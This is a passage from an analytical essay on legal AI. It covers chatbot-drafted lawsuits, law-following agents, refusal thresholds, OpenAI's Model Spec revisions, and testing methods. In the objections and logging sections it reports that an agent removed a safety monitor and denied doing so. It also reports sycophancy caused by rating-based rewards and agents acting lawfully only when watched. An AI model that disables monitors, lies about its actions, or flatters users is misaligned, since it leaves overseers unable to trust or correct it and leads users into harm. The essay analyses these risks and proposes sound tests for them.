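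*The New Pro Se* reports that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 28% to 36% in civil rights cases but by less than one percentage point in labour cases, the category that includes most federal claims for unpaid wages. Even if chatbots are encouraging people to sue, they don't yet seem to be leading many more misclassified workers to sue in federal court without a lawyer.

The AI-flagged complaints looked more professional but were dismissed more often. Among complaints written without a form, the flagged ones contained a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the other recent ones. Of the cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases also tended to end earlier. There was no clear difference in how often plaintiffs won, but only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment for either side.

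*The New Pro Se* offers several explanations for the gap in dismissals. Federal judges want plausible facts at this stage, and a chatbot may supply citations more readily than a specific account of what happened. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases. Or chatbots may agree with users who overrate their claims, which is what Nippon alleges happened to Dela Torre. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and many recent cases are still open, so the gap could change. Shah and Levy found little change in the mix of outcomes for self-represented people. Among their cases that were resolved quickly, dismissals rose from about 60% before ChatGPT to 63% afterwards, and settlements rose from about 20% to 23%.

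A court forecast could have helped these plaintiffs. Someone who learned that judges dismiss most complaints like theirs might look for a lawyer, correct the weak point, or decide not to file and save the $405 fee. But the same statistic could discourage a worker with a strong claim. The chatbot would therefore also have to explain why such complaints fail and whether the worker's complaint has the same fault, which requires a best reading of the law.

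Filings are also a biased sample of legal advice, because they omit people whom a chatbot dissuaded from filing, whether their claims were hopeless or good. None of these studies covers state and local courts, which hear more than 90% of US cases.

### What current products offer

Products for lawyers are built to give different kinds of answers. Blue J's worker-classification tool forecasts how a court would rule. Research assistants such as CoCounsel and Protégé give something closer to a best reading of the law, because they answer legal questions from legal sources, although both produced a forecast when the organisers of the *Chatrie* trial asked for one. A professional normally reads the answers from these products before the client does.

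A general chatbot will both predict what a court will do and say what the law requires, and its maker relies partly on usage terms to limit what people do with it. OpenAI's terms, as quoted by AI Law Wiki, prohibit using its services for tailored legal advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". In court, OpenAI similarly argued that Nippon should direct its complaint at the individuals who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions, according to Law360's summary in *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026).

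The terms are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other argument to the judge, that ChatGPT advances access to justice by helping people who represent themselves. Those people need the help because they usually have no licensed professional involved, and for the same reason the terms, read literally, forbid this use.

Usage terms also govern the user and don't by themselves change what the model writes. A chatbot could answer the contractor question with just "60%" and still comply with any rule about licensed professionals, provided the manager showed the answer to the firm's lawyer. If one of the workers asked the same chatbot whether the firm owes them overtime and got a careful, correct account of the statute, the worker could still breach the terms by relying on it alone.

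## How professional duties could shape deployment

Usage terms don't specify what a legal answer should contain, so the system's builder has to decide. The builder could have the system give only forecasts of what courts will do, only statements of what the law requires, both under separate labels, or whichever suits the user's task. Suppose the manager of the invented firm describes how the workers do their jobs and asks each kind of system whether the firm can treat them as contractors.

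### Four answers to the contractor question

A forecast-only system might answer:

> If this went to court, there would be about a 60% chance that the judge would find that your workers are employees. If so, you would owe a penalty of about $400,000.

Forecasting court rulings suits a lawyer negotiating a settlement better than it suits the manager, and the builder can check the forecasts against later rulings. The builder also has to decide whether to include the 5% chance of an inspection. Including it comes close to telling the firm to go ahead, even though the answer makes no explicit recommendation.

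A duty-only system might answer:

> No. Your supervisors set the shifts and the workers can't send substitutes, so under the statute they are employees and you must pay them overtime. If you want to use contractors, you will have to give up that control.

This answer is what Hart's puzzled man wants to know, and it includes a reason he can check. But a flat "no" hides judges' disagreement about the test. It would also serve some workers badly, such as those in Mexico City who needed to know how little of their severance pay they were likely to collect.

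A system that gives both might answer:

> On the best reading of the statute, your workers are employees and it requires you to treat them that way. Judges disagree about this test, and there is about a 60% chance that a court would find against you. That doubt doesn't make your plan lawful, and the workers can sue even if no inspector comes.

An answer that gives both the legal duty and a forecast of what a court will do gives the manager and the settlement lawyer what they need. But the builder has to get both parts right, and the forecast adds nothing if the model has only restated the law as a percentage. Nobody has tested whether people who read both parts act on the duty or just remember the number.

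The last design changes the answer to suit what the user is doing.

| Task | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Planning conduct | Treat the workers as employees, or change how they work so that they really are independent. I can compare the cost of each. |
| Defending past conduct | You have probably underpaid these workers. Start paying them correctly, keep every roster and contract, and see an employment lawyer before you reply to the inspector. |
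| Litigating | The workers are employees on the best reading, and you have about a 60% chance of losing $400,000. Leaving legal costs aside, it makes sense to accept an offer below $240,000. |

Fitting the answer to the user's task is closest to how a good lawyer works, but the system has to identify the task correctly. A manager who is still planning could pretend to be in court already, though he would gain little, since a lawyer could properly have given him the forecast anyway. The greater risk is that the system misunderstands an honest user. A café owner who gets an answer meant for a litigator may never learn what the rule is. The system can prevent this by including its best reading of the law in every answer, in one sentence if necessary, and letting the task determine what else to include. Litigators would then have to read a sentence telling them what they already know.

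Each design also needs a policy on telling users how likely a law is to be enforced. Pepper and Luban would both let a lawyer answer a client who asks about inspections, but they disagree about whether the lawyer should volunteer the information. A cautious builder could therefore have the system give published inspection rates when a user asks, along with a reminder that workers can bring their own claims.

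### Agents that have to act

An adviser can report a 60% chance and let the manager decide whether to pay the overtime. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out computer tasks on its own, has to make that choice itself if it runs Friday's payroll.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that developers design agents to refuse illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would probably do the user more harm than good. A henchman running the firm's payroll would calculate an expected gain of $38,000 and pay the workers as contractors. Holmes's bad man reasons the same way, but on Luban's reading he pays when he loses a case, whereas a henchman might obstruct collection of the debt, like Luban's "very bad man".

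O'Keefe and colleagues are most concerned about government. Officials who break the law risk prosecution, and someone trying to seize power needs soldiers and civil servants to cooperate. Replacing these people with obedient software would remove both safeguards. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require agents in sensitive government posts to pass a test of lawfulness before deployment. They are unsure what to require of private firms in advance.

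A law-following agent needs a way to decide what the law is. If it relies on its own reading, it may reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule, since courts have the authority to settle disputed law. But many rules that bind the executive branch never reach a court, a difficulty the Office of Legal Counsel already faces.

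The prediction also has to exclude improper influences on the ruling. An agent could make a favourable ruling more likely by hiding evidence or bribing a judge, but neither would make its conduct lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the problem to the "Erie guess", in which a US federal court that must apply state law predicts how the state's highest court would decide. A federal judge making that prediction may not consider whether the state court's swing vote is easy to bribe.

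The same restriction changes the number in the contractor case. The 60% accounts for the chance that the workers can't prove who set their shifts, but the payroll agent has the rosters. If that proof fails in 20% of trials and the workers lose all of those, they must win 75% of the trials in which the court learns the facts, since 0.80 × 0.75 is 0.60. An agent deciding whether the plan is lawful should therefore use 75%, although a lawyer valuing a settlement should still use 60%.

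More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) repeat the suggestion that agents might judge legality by predicting what courts will do, but add that prediction is "not the whole picture", because explanations matter in law. An argument graph can supply an explanation by linking each step of a legal argument to the conclusion it supports. Researchers have built such graphs for US trade secret law and for the ownership of wild animals. If a payroll agent produced one, the firm's lawyer could find the step that fails, which isn't possible from a 75% prediction alone.

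### A threshold for uncertain law

An agent that refused every act that might be unlawful would refuse much ordinary business. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how strict agents should be, but they doubt that agents should refuse every such act. It is often hard to predict how a law applies, and legal systems develop partly because people sometimes disobey the law.

One way to set a threshold is to compare the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that an act is unlawful, *H* the harm it does if it is, and *B* the benefit that refusing would forgo if the act is lawful. Going ahead is better on balance only if

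*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *B*

which is the same as

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Refusing would cost the firm its $50,000 saving. If misclassification costs the workers about the same amount, the threshold is 50%, and the agent should refuse at either 60% or 75%. A builder who counts an unlawful loss four times as heavily as a lost saving would get a threshold of 20%. For an act that could do 99 times as much harm as good, the threshold would be 1%.

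The formula resembles the bad man's calculation, but it leaves out the odds of getting caught and includes the workers' loss. A follower of Hart might object that nobody may trade a duty against a saving, but the trade-off applies only to doubt about what the law is. The formula never permits an act that is certainly unlawful, because at *p* = 100% no benefit is large enough.

Tax advisers' confidence levels offer a simpler rule. At a 60% chance of losing, the contractor plan roughly meets "substantial authority" but not "more likely than not", and at 75% it meets neither. The choice of level therefore matters less here than whether the agent is allowed to benefit from the workers' missing evidence.

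An agent that thousands of firms use needs a stricter threshold than one lawyer advising one client. Suppose 1,000 firms each take an action with a 20% chance of being unlawful. About 200 firms would break the law if the cases are unrelated, but if they all depend on the same disputed point, there is a 20% chance that all 1,000 would. It would be sensible for a lawyer to examine that point once, before the agent acts on it for any firm.

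### Refusing to act and refusing to discuss

A legal AI that is barred from acting illegally can still discuss enforcement. Stating a published inspection rate is normally lawful, and the American professional rules let lawyers discuss the consequences of a client's plan. A law-following system could treat the manager's requests as follows.

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| How often do inspectors check worker status? | Give the published figures and explain that the workers can sue |
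| What would make these workers real contractors? | Explain, and draft agreements that match how they will work |
| Pay them as contractors from Friday | Refuse, explain why, and offer to run the payroll with them as employees |
| Backdate their contracts before the inspector comes | Refuse, and warn that this could be fraud |

Sharing information can also count as help, as when someone passes on a leaked inspection schedule. But blocking the whole subject of enforcement would repeat the fault of the models in the EVIL benchmark that withheld help and explained nothing, and it would stop a worker from finding out how to report the firm.

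### Objections to law-following AI

Agents that nearly always comply could make some laws harsher than legislators intended. The workshop proceedings give the example of European data protection law, which regulators enforce selectively. If automated monitoring checked every website, rules that now rarely cause problems for anyone would start to do so. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws.

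Part of the answer is to limit which laws the agents must follow. O'Keefe and colleagues think it much more important that an agent refrain from murder than from jaywalking. This doesn't settle the contractor case, because wage law is both important and seldom enforced. The workers would say they are owed stricter compliance. The firm has a fairer complaint about its competitors, because if its payroll agent requires overtime pay and a rival's doesn't, the firm pays $50,000 more for the same work. Pepper made a similar argument about lawyers who keep quiet about enforcement, and here it supports applying the same requirement to every payroll agent.

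Designers must also choose whether an agent follows the text of a law or its purpose. In Simon's welfare example, a woman could restore her benefits by paying a relative a nominal rent. An agent that follows only the text would set up the payment, while one that follows purpose would first check whether the regulation was meant to prevent it. If the agent instead predicts what courts will do, the designer doesn't have to choose where courts have already done so, as they have for tax schemes with no economic purpose. Elsewhere the designer has to decide, and according to the proceedings, some of these decisions affect how money is divided between consumers and companies.

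Human lawyers make the same choices, but they choose differently, so some usually oppose a bad reading of the law. Millions of copies of one agent would apply that reading everywhere. Following the courts doesn't remove the danger, since a single trial judge's ruling might then change every agent's conduct at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that disputes about the law governing these agents should first go to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

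Another objection is that a machine can only simulate obedience. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that people dispute whether an AI could take Hart's internal point of view, but argue that developers can design one to behave as if it did. This is enough for the workers, who want their overtime whether or not the payroll software takes that view. The objection is much stronger against an agent that behaves lawfully only when someone is checking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so. Such an agent could pass a test of lawfulness and still break the law once deployed.

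Finally, a system that withholds the odds of a court outcome could hurt people who can't afford lawyers, because they may have nobody else to ask. This is a good argument against the duty-only design but a weak one against law-following AI, which restricts what an agent does and leaves it free to explain the odds.

An agent could still refuse some groups of users more often than others. The proceedings describe an agent that learns in training that men commit more violent crime, and so refuses a man's request that it would have granted if a woman had made it. That could breach discrimination law even if nobody intended to discriminate. Testers can look for this by changing only the description of the user, as EVIL did.

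### The rules that developers write for their models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes following relevant professional norms and attending to the people affected. A model that applied these values to the contractor question would make clear that the 60% is an estimate and mention what the workers stand to lose.

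The revision gives the law more prominence in its treatment of illegal conduct. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found that the stated purpose of "root" rules, which no user or developer can override, now emphasises preventing violations of applicable laws and exposure of private information. He dislikes the change because it puts less weight on preventing physical harm. The revision also adds that a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, so a payroll agent could not have another agent backdate the contracts. It tells models to follow the spirit of their instructions as well as the letter, but this concerns what users and developers want. A model could therefore follow the spirit of a manager's request and still defeat the purpose of a statute.

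The Spec's guidance on candour tells models to raise consequences that the user may have overlooked, and then to leave the decision to the user. A model that decides what people really want is "substituting its own judgment", in OpenAI's words, and risks paternalism. Pepper defends lawyers' advice on similar grounds. The argument works well for a choice that mostly affects the person making it, such as whether to send an angry email, one of OpenAI's examples. But the manager's choice mostly affects the workers, who are not part of the conversation. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and the contractor question is a difficult case.

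Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule from the February 2025 version headed "Provide information without giving regulated advice". The line is hard to draw. Explaining the tests for employment is information, but applying them to the manager's rosters is advice, and he needs the tests applied. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises. How they do so matters as much as any rule on legal advice, because a manager who calls the workers "independent business owners" has already assumed the answer to his question.

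Most of the Spec consists of defaults that developers and users can change, and OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a case in which a deployed model departed from the Spec. The Spec discouraged sycophancy, but an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, partly because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

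Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its model Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. The difference resembles the one between Simon's view that lawyers should judge the merits of each case and a professional code that lists what they may not do. An approach based on character may cope better with a question that no rule anticipated, but outsiders can check compliance with a rule more easily. Both companies still have to show that their models behave as the documents describe.

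### Whether legal AI should owe loyalty

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, must put another person's interests first. According to the workshop proceedings, participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots have all the features that traditionally justify fiduciary duties. The law could impose those duties on the companies that provide chatbots, or perhaps on the systems themselves.

Loyalty of this kind would forbid the flattery that Nippon alleges in the Dela Torre case, because agreeing with a client who is wrong doesn't serve the client. It would also expose a conflict of interest for the developer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. Refusing to discuss employment law may protect the developer but leave the user without help.

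The duty is harder to apply when both sides use the same product. A law firm could not normally advise both the manager and the workers in the same dispute, but a general chatbot may. Keeping their conversations separate protects confidences, but testing would be needed to show whether the system interprets the statute the same way for both.

Loyalty to the firm also does little to protect the workers, unless the duty includes obeying the law, as some accounts of fiduciary law hold. Some workshop participants would go further and have AI systems owe duties to many people, possibly including the general public. The payroll agent would then weigh the workers' interests directly. But a user could no longer rely on its loyalty, and someone would have to decide how much weight each interest gets. It seems better to keep the duty to the user narrow and let the law protect everyone else.

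### What to log

Logs let people challenge an agent's decision and work out who is responsible for it. A log of advice should contain the facts the user gave, the sources the system retrieved, the best reading of the law, the forecast and any enforcement figure the user saw. An agent's log should also contain each action and refusal, and the name of anyone who approved an action. A payroll agent's log should be kept for at least three years, because US workers have that long to sue over a wilful breach.

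The episode with OpenAI's safety monitor shows why the agent must not be able to edit its own log. A record of what the agent did is also better evidence than its account of its reasoning, which may be as incomplete as the judges' reasons in the war-crimes experiment.

Logging can hurt the user, because the record, like a lawyer's letter, could help prove that the firm broke the law wilfully. The law normally protects the confidentiality of a client's conversation with a lawyer, but it may not give a conversation with a general chatbot the same protection. The system should warn users of this before they describe what they have done.

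### When to bring in a lawyer

According to the workshop proceedings, agents should consult human lawyers in some situations, but not every time a legal question arises, since that would remove most of the reason for using an agent. As a rough rule, a review is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. If a review costs $1,000 and halves the chance of a wrong decision that would cost the firm or the workers $50,000, it pays for itself once the chance of error without review exceeds 4%. If the system has a 40% chance of being wrong about the contractors, the review reduces the expected loss by $10,000, before subtracting its $1,000 cost.

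Some circumstances should trigger a referral regardless of the sum, including a letter from an inspector, a court deadline, a possible crime, or a conflict between the user's account and the documents. The builder can also have the system answer the question several times and refer it if the answers disagree, though answers that agree can still be wrong.

A referral to a lawyer doesn't help a worker who can't pay for one. The system should direct the worker to a legal aid service or to the labour department, which takes complaints for free, and prepare a short summary of the facts for the worker to bring. It should still explain the worker's rights, because replacing that explanation with a referral would leave people with less help than they had before.

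### What to disclose about training

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow, and how reliably the agents do so. Developers of AI legal advisers should also disclose other information, above all whether training rewarded accurate forecasts, good results for clients, legal quality or users' approval, since only some of these favour the best reading of the law.

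The builder should publish the test results that a buyer needs to judge a forecast, and list the courts and years that the data cover. If the system gives enforcement odds, it should show their source and whether they cover private lawsuits. Most managers won't read any of this, but their lawyers might, and so might a regulator or a worker's lawyer who suspects that the system favours employers.

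### How to test for loophole-seeking

A tester can change who benefits from an answer and check whether the AI's account of the law changes too. For example, a manager and a worker could ask the same question with identical facts. The AI should give both the same forecast of what a court will do and the same best reading of the law. Choi and colleagues used this method when they swapped the tax rates in their invented statutes.

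Some answers will differ by chance, so the tester also needs pairs in which the same person asks the same question twice. If the reading changes in 2% of those pairs and in 10% of the pairs with different askers, about 140 pairs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

Another test raises the inspection rate from 5% to 50%. The expected penalty should rise from $12,000 to $120,000, but the system's account of the firm's duty should not change. If the system classifies the workers as contractors at the low rate and employees at the high one, it is basing its reading of the law on the odds of enforcement.

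Advice about plans needs a different check. The tester offers the system two plans that save the firm the same amount and carry the same forecast. One gives the workers real independence, and the other only changes the paperwork. A system that rates them equally is optimising for the client's payoff. Unlike EVIL, the test should also include lawful requests that look suspicious, such as a manager asking how contractors may legally work.

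Testers have to watch what an agent does with real tools, such as a payroll program and a folder of contracts. Some runs should appear unmonitored. Under the new Model Spec, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test. Comparing the runs that appear monitored with those that don't would show how far a model follows that rule.

Developers can spoil all of these tests by training on them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its own models follow the Spec. An outside tester should write the legal cases, keep some unpublished, and replace them as the law changes.
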